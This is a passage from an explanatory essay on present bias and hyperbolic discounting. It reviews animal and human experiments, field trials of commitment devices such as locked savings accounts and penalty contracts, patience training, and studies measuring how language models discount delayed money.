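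People cannot consume money when they receive it in the laboratory, which creates a further difficulty. Adults in experiments that pay in points usually wait for the larger number of points, and look far more patient than pigeons. But they exchange the points for money only at the end of the session, so getting points sooner does not benefit them. In 1996 the psychologists Jackson and Hackenberg put pigeons in the same position. The birds chose between one token immediately and three after six seconds, and could exchange each token for two seconds of food. When the exchange came at the same time for either choice, four of six pigeons consistently waited for the three tokens. In a later test with three birds, all waited when the exchange times were equal, and all switched to the single token when it brought an earlier exchange. The birds were impatient for food, and cared about the timing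 of tokens only when it affected the timing of food.

### Asking the same people twice

In an experiment in Halevy's 2015 paper, people chose between a sooner payment and a larger one a week later, both when the sooner payment was immediate and when it was weeks away. After those weeks had passed, they returned and chose again between the payments that had been weeks away. This let Halevy test each person's choices for stationarity, time invariance and time consistency separately.

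At least half of the subjects were time-consistent, and about three quarters of these had stationary preferences. Of the subjects who were inconsistent, about half also had stationary preferences. If exactly half were consistent, the whole group divides as follows:

| | Stationary at the first session | Not stationary at the first session |
|---|---|---|
| Made the same choice later | 37.5% | 12.5% |
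| Changed their choice | 25% | 25% |

A researcher who saw only the first session would have expected the 37.5% in the right-hand column to change their minds. A third of them did not, and the researcher would have missed half of the people who changed their minds. Sliding present bias can account for at most the 25% in the lower right-hand corner. The 25% beside them changed their choice although they had treated near and distant payments alike, perhaps because they needed cash more in one week than in another.

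Money may also be the wrong reward for finding present bias. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) asked students at Berkeley to divide dull work, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates a week apart. The students divided it once in advance and again on the first of the two dates. The experimenters then picked one of each student's decisions at random and made the student carry it out. The students received their payment for the whole study at the end, so they could not get money sooner by dividing the work differently.

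When the work was about to begin, the students assigned about 9% fewer tasks to that day than they had planned. The experimenters estimated β at about 0.9 for work. In a companion study of money, it was about 0.97, which indicates almost no present bias. This fits the results with tokens, because people with savings or a credit card don't have to spend a payment on the day it arrives, whereas an hour of transcription is unpleasant while they are doing it.

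Augenblick and colleagues also offered the students a commitment that made their advance decision more likely to count than their later one. When it was free, 59% took it, and these students had shown more present bias in their earlier decisions than those who refused. Hardly anyone would pay more than 25 cents for it. The students may still have been aware of their bias, because a commitment is worth little to an agent whose earlier and later preferences nearly agree, like the consumer with 66 units who would lose only 0.4% of the stock by departing from the plan.

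Carrying out only one randomly drawn choice may make people look less present-biased than they are. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing two days in advance and again when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when workers knew that their choice would take effect than when it might not. If random draws do have this effect, a β of 0.9 from an experiment that uses one is probably too close to 1 to describe ordinary decisions, which people know will take effect.

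The men in *Restricting Temptations* rated erotic images, rewards they consumed as soon as they received them. They then chose between seeing an image they liked a little immediately and one they liked a lot after a delay. In one task, the lesser image remained available throughout the delay, so they had to keep resisting it. In another, they could remove that option in advance. All trials lasted equally long, so choosing the lesser image saved no time. The more impulsive men benefited more from precommitment, in line with Kurth-Nelson and Redish's prediction that the most impulsive agents have the strongest preference for commitment if it is offered long enough before the choice.

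Experiments also support one part of Ainslie's bargaining theory, the claim that grouping choices makes an agent more patient. Gomes-Ng and colleagues cite studies in which subjects waited for the larger reward more often when one choice also applied to the next few trials. However, the experimenters grouped the choices, so these studies do not show that people can hold themselves to a rule without help.

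### Pooled estimates of present bias

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. In a convex time budget, people divide a sum of money or an amount of work between two dates instead of choosing one date, and the experimenter varies the rate of exchange between them. The average β was between 0.95 and 0.97. The estimates varied widely between studies, mainly because studies of effort and other non-monetary rewards found more present bias than studies of money.

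Researchers and journals may be more likely to report results that show present bias than results that do not. An imprecise study can show a statistically significant bias only if its estimate of the present-bias parameter is far below 1, so under selective reporting, less precise estimates tend to be more extreme. Imai and colleagues found a modest pattern of this kind, and correcting for it weakened the difference between money and other rewards.

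*Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), by Cheung, Tymula and Wang, covers a wider range of methods, with 81 estimates from 62 papers. The average β was 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. They too found that selective reporting had exaggerated present bias. Their corrected average was 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 0.92.

The lower of these averages imply that a person would break plans more often. Suppose δ is 0.99 per day and a person chooses between a reward and a larger one a day later. With β = 0.96, their preference reverses only if the later reward is 1% to 5% larger. The range is 1% to 16% with β = 0.87 and 1% to 53% with β = 0.66. On any of these estimates, the average person would keep to a plan to wait for 30 instead of taking 16. The hyperbolic agent with k = 1 per day, which reverses that choice, is far more present-biased than the average participant.

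An average β is also a poor guide to individuals. An average of 0.87 could arise if everyone had that β, or if a minority were severely biased and the rest had no bias. As Jackson and Yariv warn, fitting one curve to people with different constant discount rates can also make the group appear present-biased when none of its members is.

### Noisy foresight

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, offer an explanation of reversals in which the agent cares equally about all dates but has to estimate how good future events will be. It imagines each event and gets an estimate that is correct on average but contains random error, with variance σ²t that grows with the delay t. The agent also knows from experience how utilities usually vary. Suppose their average is zero and their variance is v.

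A Bayesian agent does not take a noisy estimate at face value. It moves the estimate towards the usual level, and moves it further the noisier it is. If the true utility of an event is u, the agent will on average judge it to be worth

u × v/(v + σ²t) = u/(1 + kt), where k = σ²/v.

This is the hyperbolic discount function, even though the agent is perfectly patient. With k = 1 per day, its average estimates match the values that Miller and Yampolskiy's agent gives to 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, so its choices reverse in the same way.

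But this agent does not want to bind itself, because its Tuesday self will want the same thing as its Monday self and will estimate both rewards more accurately. If it favours Wednesday's reward on Monday but Tuesday's reward on Tuesday, it has reason to trust the later estimates. It would even give up some reward to keep its options open. An observer who knew that the rewards were worth 16 and 30 could see that a binding would help, but the agent cannot know this. On Monday, it considers its estimates as likely to be too high as too low, so it does not expect to change its mind in any particular direction.

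Willingness to pay for commitment would therefore be evidence against Gabaix and Laibson's explanation, but a lack of interest in commitment would not be evidence for it, because naive agents with real present bias also see no need to bind themselves. The Berkeley students' choices are some evidence that noise is not the whole explanation, since those who had shown more present bias were more likely to choose commitment. The evidence would be stronger if they had been willing to pay for the commitment, because a student who was almost indifferent might have accepted a free one out of curiosity.

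People's predictions about their own choices provide another test. A sophisticated present-biased person expects to do less work than they would now like, while Gabaix and Laibson's agent, who is patient but has noisy foresight, expects no systematic change. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), Augenblick and Rabin estimated β at about 0.83 but found that participants predicted almost no present bias in their own later choices. This fits both noisy foresight and naive present bias. In a more recent online experiment, participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a future one, and predicted that they would choose 10% fewer. They seem to have known about most of their bias, which Gabaix and Laibson's agent would not.

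Experimenters could also vary how well people can foresee the outcome. Gabaix and Laibson's explanation implies that people should discount less when they have experience of the reward or time to think, and more when distracted. Real present bias should remain even when a person knows exactly what each option will be like. The pigeons come close to this condition, since they ate the same amounts of grain after the same delays for hundreds of sessions. Four of Ainslie and Herrnstein's six birds still went back to the smaller amount when it became immediate again, and three of Ainslie's ten learned to remove a temptation, although poor foresight alone would have given them no reason to do so.

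## Field trials of commitment devices and of patience training

Economists have offered commitment devices to bank clients, smokers and office workers, and in most trials only a minority accepted. Fewer researchers have tried to change how people weigh the future. Teaching people and having them vividly imagine the future seem to make them somewhat more patient, but trials rarely measure whether their discount rates also become closer to constant.

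### Locked accounts, forfeited deposits and penalty contracts

Green Bank, a rural bank in the Philippines, offered 710 of its clients an account that they could not draw on until they reached a date or savings total they had chosen. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the lock was its main attraction. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports that 202 clients, or 28%, opened one. After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer, including people who refused it, than in a control group. This difference was about 81% of clients' initial savings.

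The lock may not explain all of the increase in savings. Marketers visited another group of clients and encouraged them to save in their existing accounts. Savings rose more in the locked-account group than in this marketing group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Half of the people who opened a locked account never made a second deposit. Of the 62 who had locked their money until they reached a certain total, only six reached it within the year. Clients who had locked their money until a chosen date almost always left it in the account when that date came, although many had only the opening deposit of 100 pesos there.

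In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines an account where they could deposit money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Only 11% signed up. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, and surprise tests at 12 months showed that the effect had lasted. If the offer changed the behaviour only of those who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points, a large effect for a contract that offers no financial reward.

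Still, about two thirds of the smokers who signed up failed the test and lost their deposits, which averaged 277 pesos. Those who passed had deposited an average of 1,080 pesos. The larger deposits may have helped them quit, or smokers who were already determined to quit may have been willing to risk more.

Commitments failed far less often in a year-long trial with data-entry workers in India. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, offered workers a contract that let them set a daily target and halved their pay if they missed it. Workers who met the target earned only their usual piece rate, so the contract could never pay more for the same work. Workers chose the contract 36% of the time, and using it raised output as much as an 18% increase in the piece rate would have. They met about 97% of their targets, most of which were low.

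The workers also entered steadily more data as payday approached. According to the research centre J-PAL, output was about 8% higher at the end of the pay cycle than at the beginning. A worker who discounted at a constant 5% a year would value pay a week away only 0.1% less than pay today, which is far too little to explain the rise. A hyperbolic curve would predict a steady rise, whereas quasi-hyperbolic discounting with periods of one day would predict a jump on payday itself, because it applies the same extra discount to every later day.

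Workers whose output rose most before payday also tended to gain most from the penalty contracts, and Kaur and colleagues found that this correlation grew with experience. Present bias could produce both the rise and the gain, and the growing correlation suggests that workers gradually learned how biased they were.

### Savers who default on their own commitment

The low failure rate among the data-entry workers is unusual. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) describes a trial with 913 people on low and middle incomes, most of them women who managed a household budget. Marketers from 1st Valley Bank, also in the Philippines, helped them plan how to save for a large expense such as school fees or house repairs. The marketers then offered half of the sample a contract that required regular deposits and imposed a penalty, which the saver chose, for falling behind. A quarter of the sample could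 open a locked account like Green Bank's, and the rest were a control group.

The contract for regular deposits raised average savings by 429 pesos, almost three times as much as the locked account did. But 63 of the 114 people who signed it defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

| Commitment | Accepted | Average effect | Did not follow through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked account, Green Bank | 28% | 411 pesos more in savings after a year | 50% made no second deposit |
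| Locked account, 1st Valley Bank | 42% | 148 pesos more by the planned date | 79% made no second deposit |
| Regular deposits, 1st Valley Bank | 27% | 429 pesos more by the planned date | 55% defaulted |
| Smokers' deposits | 11% | 3 points more likely to pass the test | 66% failed the test |
| Penalty contract at work | 36% of the time | Same as an 18% higher piece rate | 3% missed the target |

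The savings and smoking figures are averages over everyone who received the offer, while the penalty contract figure is the effect of using the contract.

Bad luck cannot explain most of the defaults. In an earlier draft, John (2015) estimates from a survey of illnesses, job losses and other emergencies that such shocks would have made 29% of savers default over 12 weeks, at a roughly even pace. But 35 of the 63 defaulters never made a second deposit, and they paid the penalty and got nothing in return. When the bank let savers order the contract again, 33 of the 51 who had completed it did so, but only 18 of the 63 defaulters did.

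John's explanation is partial naivety, which means that people know they are present-biased but underestimate how much. For example, someone might earn 1,000 pesos in each of two months, with a 30% chance each month that the income fails, and want to buy something that costs 1,600 and is worth 1,800 to them. They have to save 600 in the first month, which gives them an expected benefit worth 740 pesos in the second. With β = 0.5, they value this benefit at only 370 when the time comes to save, so they will not save unless a penalty of at least 230 makes up the difference.

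While both months are still in the future, the plan has an expected gain of 98. The saver must pay a penalty of 230 if the first month's income fails, which has an expected cost of 69. This is less than the gain, so the contract is worth signing. The table compares this person with three others whose β is 0.3.

| True β | β the person expects to have | Penalty they think they need | What they do |
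|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 230 | Sign, and save if their income arrives |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 378 | Refuse, because the expected penalty of 113 exceeds the gain of 98 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 82 | Sign, then default and lose 82 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | None | Refuse, because they expect to save anyway |

In this model, people who partly understand their own bias do worst, and those who see it clearly may sensibly refuse to bind themselves. People choose the smallest penalty they think will work, so any underestimate of their bias leads to default. A saver who chose a larger penalty to allow for error would be safer but would lose more when their income failed.

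The trial gives this account some support, since about 80% of the savers chose the lowest penalty the bank allowed. To measure self-knowledge, John asked people how they would ideally spread ten free restaurant meals over two years, and how they would be tempted to spread them. Among people whose answers to money questions showed present bias, those who reported more temptation were less likely to sign. If they did sign, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less often. These results come from few people, because only about 17% of the sample showed present bias. Slightly more, 19%, were more patient about the present than about the future, which suggests that many of the answers were noisy.

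Commitment devices without a penalty may be safer than those with one. *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of HIV testing among men in Malawi who were at high risk of infection. Most of the men who put down a deposit, refundable only if they got tested, lost it. Ordinary appointments more than doubled the rate of testing, and the effect was concentrated among men who had wanted a commitment. A man who misjudges himself loses no money by missing an appointment, but the lack of a penalty also gives him less reason to turn up.

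### Why so few people bind themselves

Simple theory predicts that any sophisticated agent with present bias will want to bind itself, at least if the price is low. Strotz already saw that people bind themselves less than his theory implied, and he thought this needed more explanation than the fact that they do it at all. His explanation was that people are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they will pay to keep options open as well as to close them.

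Green Bank tried to reduce this problem by releasing locked money for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if the client could document it. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. More than 70% of clients still refused the account, but they could have had other uses for the money that they couldn't document.

Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, calculates the value of a commitment to someone who is unsure how busy they will be. In the model, a person has to do a task once, and each day of delay leaves them worse off by a fixed amount. The effort required varies from day to day, and they learn each morning how much the task would take that day. They can leave the timing open or bind themselves in advance to do the task on the first day, however much effort it takes. The contract cannot make exceptions for busy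 days, because nobody else can check how busy they are.

Laibson's main example has β = 0.7, a delay cost of $5 a day and an effort cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $40. Someone who makes no commitment does the task on the first day when the effort costs less than about $14.70. That limit is too low by their own long-run standard, which would set it at $20. Even so, effort and delay together cost them $16 on average, only $1 more than the $15 for someone with no present bias. Committing to the first day would cost them $20 on average, because they would have to do the task even if that day were very busy.

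Commitment becomes worthwhile if every day is about equally busy, since waiting then has little benefit. The table shows the results of Laibson's formulas for a task that always costs between $18 and $22.

| Effort cost of the task | β the person expects to have | Expected cost if unbound | Cost if bound to the first day | Perceived gain from binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $40 | 0.7 | $16.00 | $20 | −$4.00 |
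| $18 to $22 | 0.7 | $23.70 | $20 | $3.70 |
| $18 to $22 | 0.85 | $20.40 | $20 | $0.40 |

Even the person in the second row would not set up the contract if doing so took $5 worth of money and trouble. The person in the third row is partially naive. They have the same true β of 0.7 but expect to put the task off much less than they will, so they would pay at most 40 cents. The Berkeley students who took a free commitment but would hardly pay 25 cents for one may have been making a similar calculation.

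Laibson concludes that demand for commitment is a special case and notes that the market provides very little commitment without help from behavioural economists. Even stickK, a website for commitment contracts, had such help from Dean Karlan, a co-founder who worked on both the Green Bank and the smoking trials.

Laibson's model covers a one-time task and assumes that delaying it does only modest harm. Somebody who smokes for another twenty years loses much more than a few dollars, and one binding act might settle many later choices, which would make it more valuable. The model is therefore better at explaining why people don't sign contracts to fill in forms than why 89% of the smokers refused. Many of those smokers may not have planned to quit, and others may have feared failing and losing their money.

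### People who commit themselves in both directions

Low take-up is therefore weak evidence that people are unaware of their bias. High take-up might seem better evidence that they are aware of it, because people who expect to keep their plans have no reason to risk a penalty.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested this idea with more than a thousand members of an American gym. Members could choose to receive money unconditionally, or only if they visited the gym at least a set number of times over the next four weeks. The condition might make sense for someone who now wanted to go but expected to skip visits later. The researchers also offered the reverse contract, which paid only if the member went less often than the set number. About half of the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less.

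People who expect to be too lazy to go to the gym have a reason to choose a contract that penalises them for staying away, but not one that penalises them for going. Carrera and colleagues attribute much of the demand for the contracts to noise in how people value them. Among people who have no use for commitment, this noise can only raise take-up, because those who undervalue a contract refuse it, as they would have anyway, while those who overvalue it enough accept it. Some members may also have accepted a contract to please the researchers, or to show they were confident of reaching the target anyway.

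The researchers measured self-knowledge separately by asking members how much a payment for each visit would be worth to them and how often they expected to go. A person who values the payment at more than they expect to earn from it probably wants the incentive to change their behaviour. As a group, the members were substantially present-biased and only partly aware of it, but those who showed more awareness were hardly more likely to accept a commitment contract. When the researchers gave some members information that made them more aware of their bias, demand for the contracts fell. John's model implies this result for people who discover that the penalty is too weak or the risk of paying it is too high.

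The contracts to go more increased attendance, but Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering them left members worse off on balance, and that paying members a little for each visit would have increased attendance more efficiently.

Trials have found different predictors of who accepts commitment. At Green Bank, women who were more impatient about the present than about the future in a survey were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the locked account. The difference among men was under 5 points and could have been due to chance. At 1st Valley Bank, this present bias did not predict who opened an almost identical account. Women with more say in their household and people who faced strong demands for money from relatives and neighbours were more likely to open one. They may have wanted to protect their savings from other people rather than from their own later selves. Ashraf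 and colleagues considered this explanation for the Green Bank results but found little sign of it, since married women were no more likely than single women to open the account.

Accepting a commitment contract once is not enough to show self-knowledge. The data-entry workers provide better evidence, because they chose repeatedly and those whose effort varied most with payday gained most from the contracts. People's forecasts of their own behavior are also more informative than their agreement to a contract, if researchers can compare the forecasts with what they later do. John points out that experience may not teach people enough. Savers may know that they can't save on their own and still have no idea how they will behave under a penalty, since they have never faced one.

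### Paying to become more patient

All these devices leave a person's discount function unchanged. Becker and Mulligan (1997), in *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference*, ask what would happen if people could spend resources to make that function flatter. They follow an old idea in economics that people neglect the future because they find it hard to imagine. Time, money and effort can make future pleasures seem less remote. For example, parents can teach their children to think ahead, and schools can draw pupils' attention to adult life.

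In the model a person chooses how much to spend on this, S, along with how much to consume in each period. The discount factor δ(S) rises with S, but by less and less. They maximise

u(c₀) + δ(S)u(c₁) + δ(S)²u(c₂) + …,

while S uses up part of the wealth that they could otherwise consume. The person spends on patience until a little more would raise the value of the future by only as much as the lost consumption is worth.

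A two-period example shows the model's best-known implication, that wealth makes people patient. Suppose utility is the square root of consumption, and spending 10 units raises the weight on the second period from 0.5 to 0.8. Without that spending, someone with 100 units consumes 80 and then 20, for a total discounted utility of 11.2. With it, they divide the remaining 90 into about 55 and 35, for a total of 12.1, so they choose to spend the 10. Someone with only 40 units would get 7.07 without the spending and 7.01 with it, and so stays impatient. People gain more from caring about the future when they have more to look forward to. By the same reasoning, people who expect to live longer have more reason to invest in patience, and people who expect misery would do better not to think about it.

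The calculation uses the new weights to evaluate the change, as the hedonistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' work does. Under the original weight of 0.5, the wealthier person's new plan is worth only 10.4, less than the 11.2 they started with, so an agent that used its present weights would refuse the change. Refusing would be a mistake if the original weight was low only because the person could not picture the second period, since the new weight would correct that error. If they pictured it well and still cared less about it, spending to care more would not serve anything they now want.

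In Becker and Mulligan's model, a person discounts at a constant rate both before and after spending resources to become more patient. The model explains how this change might happen, but leaves out the conflict between selves that gives a hyperbolic discounter a reason to change.

Strotz supposed that most people are born overvaluing the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate. He thought this training changes some people's tastes, so that precommitment never attracts them again. Others, he thought, learn only to act consistently, and keep their original discount function underneath. They still precommit when it is safe to do so, and occasionally lapse into what he called "splurges, binges, and extravagances". He also suspected that people who think all discounting irrational had simply had an unusually strict upbringing.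 His only evidence was some general remarks about the habits of the poor, which later evidence does not clearly support.

### Teaching and imagining

Alan and Ertac (2018), in *Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, tested whether schools can do what Becker and Mulligan proposed. They wrote a course for primary schools in Istanbul that encouraged children to imagine their future selves and consider the later consequences of their actions. The children's own teachers taught it in randomly chosen schools. Afterwards, the children chose between real rewards, some smaller and sooner, others larger and later. Those who had taken the course made more patient choices than those who had not.

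The difference was still there almost three years later, and the result held in a second sample of schools and with other measures of patience. Children who had taken the course were also less likely to receive a low grade for behaviour at school. Because the difference lasted so long, they were probably not just repeating what their teachers had recently told them. They may have come to care more about the future, or they may have learned a rule that sensible children wait. Strotz's distinction applies to children as much as to adults, and patient choices alone cannot show which of these happened.

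Adults can become more patient within minutes, at least for a while, by imagining specific events in their own future, a technique called episodic future thinking. In a typical experiment, participants first describe events they are looking forward to, such as a holiday in six months. They then choose between smaller, sooner and larger, later sums of money while reminders of those events appear on the screen. A comparison group might recall past events instead. Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit (2022), in *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, combined 174 estimates from 48 articles and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.55). With an effect of this size, the average person who imagined the future would choose more patiently than about 67% of the comparison group.

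The effect was larger when the imagined events were positive, vivid and connected to the choice, and it remained after correction for selective publication. This supports the idea that poor imagination causes some impatience, as Gabaix and Laibson's model of noisy foresight implies. However, participants who have just spent several minutes imagining a pleasant future can easily guess what result the experimenter hopes for.

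Most of these experiments measured choices during the exercise or soon after it, so they show that attention can change what people choose but provide much less evidence about whether it changes their time preference. Someone who has to picture next summer at every decision has found a way to manage their impatience, but they still have to remember to do it when they are tempted, which is when their impatience gives them the least reason to.

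### More patient or more consistent

An agent that becomes more patient does not necessarily keep its plans better. The sliding hyperbolic agent with k = 1 per day can choose between 16 on Tuesday and a larger reward on Wednesday. If the larger reward is between 24 and 32, the agent plans on Monday to wait but changes its mind on Tuesday. If training halved k, it would plan to wait for a reward of 30 and then do so. But it would now change its mind for rewards between 21.3 and 24, a narrower range in which it previously took the 16 as planned.

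In the quasi-hyperbolic model, training might raise δ, β or both. Only a rise in β brings the discount rate closer to constant. If people choose only between a reward today and a larger one in a month, either change will make them wait more often. To tell the two changes apart, researchers also have to offer choices between two future dates, and preferably question the same people again later, as Halevy did.

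Lührmann, Serra-Garcia and Winter (2018), in *The Impact of Financial Education on Adolescents' Intertemporal Choices*, randomly assigned a financial education course among German secondary-school pupils, who then divided real payments between earlier and later dates. Pupils who had taken the course were less time-inconsistent, an effect that did not rely on greater patience. They were also more likely to put all the money on whichever date paid more, and they responded more sensibly to changes in the rate of return. Lührmann and colleagues conclude that the course improved the pupils' understanding of the choices and led them to consider the payments together with the rest of their money. On this reading, some of the original inconsistency was confusion, which teaching can remove without changing anyone's discount function.

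Survey answers from Green Bank's clients also suggest that patience and consistency do not always go together. Among women, those from richer households were less impatient when choosing between money now and more money in a month, as Becker and Mulligan would predict. But they were not significantly less likely to reverse, that is, to be impatient about the present and patient about the future. College made no significant difference to either, and women who had attended were, if anything, slightly more likely to reverse. These are correlations in answers to hypothetical questions, and income could reflect patience as well as cause it. But if upbringing and schooling taught people to discount at a constant rate, as Strotz supposed, we would expect better-educated clients to reverse less often.

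## Tests of time preference in language models

Researchers can easily ask language models the questions about sooner and later sums of money that economists ask people. Some models' answers follow a hyperbolic curve, but other models' answers change with the order of the options, and one model's required premium was smaller for a longer wait.

### From choices to a curve

In a typical test, researchers ask a model to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum in a year, then repeat the question with different later sums. If the model switches to waiting at $1,500, it weights a payment a year away at two thirds of an immediate one. That answer fits a hyperbolic curve with k = 0.5 per year and an exponential curve with δ = 2/3 equally well. The curves differ at longer delays, so that for a five-year wait the hyperbolic discounter would want $3,500 and the exponential one about $7,600. Researchers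 therefore ask about many delays and compare how closely each curve fits.

A model may answer the same question differently if the options are reordered or relabeled, so careful studies vary both the order and the labels. They also check that the model can do the arithmetic, because a mistake in compounding could look like impatience. *EconEvals* (2025), which covered Claude 4.5 Sonnet among other models, included a task that gave each model an interest rate and required it to choose accordingly.

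The wording also affects whose preference a test measures. *EconEvals* asked models to choose on behalf of a user, while other studies asked which outcome the model itself preferred. A model has no use for money, but a good adviser would compare the later sum with what the earlier one would grow to if the user invested it. A model that advises this way may discount at the market rate of interest even if it has no pure time preference.

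The first models tested looked impatient. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 took the earlier reward regardless of the amounts, and that GPT-4 weighed the amounts but still discounted more steeply than people. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) tested nine models and reported steeper discounting than in people for the three that passed a competence test, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since later models have replaced all of these and some have given far more patient answers.

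### Hyperbolic curves in more capable models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model would be as likely to choose as the $1,000. A hyperbolic curve fitted the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, and an exponential curve did so poorly. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, tended to fit the hyperbolic curve better and the exponential curve worse.

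Mazeika and colleagues infer that the larger models place considerable weight on the future, reasoning that a hyperbolic curve gives more weight to distant outcomes. But the shape of a curve does not determine how much weight it gives to a given date. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per month gives a payment 60 months away less than 2% of the weight of an immediate one, while an exponential discounter with a rate of 1% a month gives it 55%. The hyperbolic discounter would give more weight only to payments more than about 54 years away, far beyond the delays in the test. The inference needs the fitted value of k as well as the quality of the fit.

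The trend across models also covers only those with fairly orderly choices, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve. All the delays began at the present, as in Thaler's questions to students, so the curve may show only that the models' choices responded too little to the length of a wait, as Read found with people.

If the trend is real, the more capable of these models are no closer to discounting at a constant rate. This is weak evidence about what reflection would do, because the models had to reply with a single letter and could not examine their own pattern of choices. They may only be reproducing how people write about money and waiting.

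### When the question changes the answer

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum later. They estimated the discount rate k at 0.0025 per day for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, two small models from Alibaba. The estimate was also 0.0016 for a Gemini model and a Claude model. In an earlier study, the estimate for people was 0.013, so the models seemed five to eight times as patient.

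The researchers then varied the later sum in the same 27 questions, up to 20 times the immediate sum, to find the amount at which each Qwen3 model would switch to waiting. This time the models looked less patient than people.

| | k per day, questionnaire | Median k per day, search for a switching point | Questions with a switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.018 | 26 of 27 |
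| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.057 | 8 of 27 |
| People | 0.013 | – | – |

A reward loses half its weight for Qwen3-8B after about 625 days when measured with the questionnaire, but after about 18 days when measured with the search. The 18-day figure is based on only eight questions, because the search found no switching point for the others. The headline result, that these models discount several times less steeply than people, therefore holds with the questionnaire but not with the search.

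Written reasoning did not make the choices more stable. When Qwen3-4B had to explain its choice before answering, the number of questions with a switching point fell from 26 to 10. It chose $31 today over $85 in a week, citing possible inflation, and still chose the $31 when the later sum was $620. In some cases the model argued for one option and then chose the other. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer as a heroin patient and to explain itself, it chose to wait in 22 of the 27 original questions, although real heroin patients had discounted about twice as steeply as other people. Its explanations often mentioned recovery and self-control.

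Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts stated a deadline by which the outcome mattered. If the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The table shows how often five of the models chose the $20,000 under these deadlines, and how often they chose the ten-year payment when the prompt gave no deadline.

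| Model | Met a deadline of 1 to 5 years | Chose the ten-year payment when it was listed second | Chose the ten-year payment when it was listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | nearly 100% | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 94% | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 50% | 92% | 100% |

Only large commercial models met the deadline at least 95% of the time. Besides the three in the table, they included Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The 50% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B, reflects the order of the options. With deadlines of one to five years, the model almost always took whichever option came first. When there was no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly took whichever option came second.

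The researchers suspect that the Claude models followed a crude rule, "under ten years, take the earlier payment", instead of working out which payment could arrive in time. But the rule gives the right answer in this test, because the later payment arrives after exactly ten years. Moving that payment to seven years would show whether the models were following the rule or attending to the deadline. The smaller Claude models became sensitive to the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, which gives the suspicion some support, but Claude Opus 4.7 did not.

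The choices without a deadline are weak evidence of how patient the better models are. Taking $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months earns about 18% a year, a return that would attract many fairly impatient investors. GPT-5.4 took this offer 62.5% of the time, and always took the later payment when it was $300,000, a return of about 33% a year. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are the newest models in any of these studies, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones.

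### Choices that fit no discount function

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B, some both with and without written reasoning before the answer. They estimated how a model's chance of choosing to wait depended on the length of the wait and the premium offered for it. A model with any ordinary discount function should need a larger premium for a longer wait, but most of the models did not show this pattern. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B needed a smaller premium for a longer wait, which no discount function that falls with delay can explain.

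Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. It needed larger premiums for longer waits with or without reasoning, although the amounts differed between the two modes. In the same study, reasoning made models more consistent on general tests of rational choice, for example by reducing cycles in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Reasoning did not reliably make their choices about time more consistent.

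These results limit what can be concluded from a single fitted k. Qwen3-4B's answers to the 27-question questionnaire were 89% consistent with one value of k, yet the model showed no orderly discounting in Tak and colleagues' test. An agent like this may well choose differently on Monday and Tuesday, but one could not call the change a preference reversal without first ruling out the order of the options, the wording and chance as causes.

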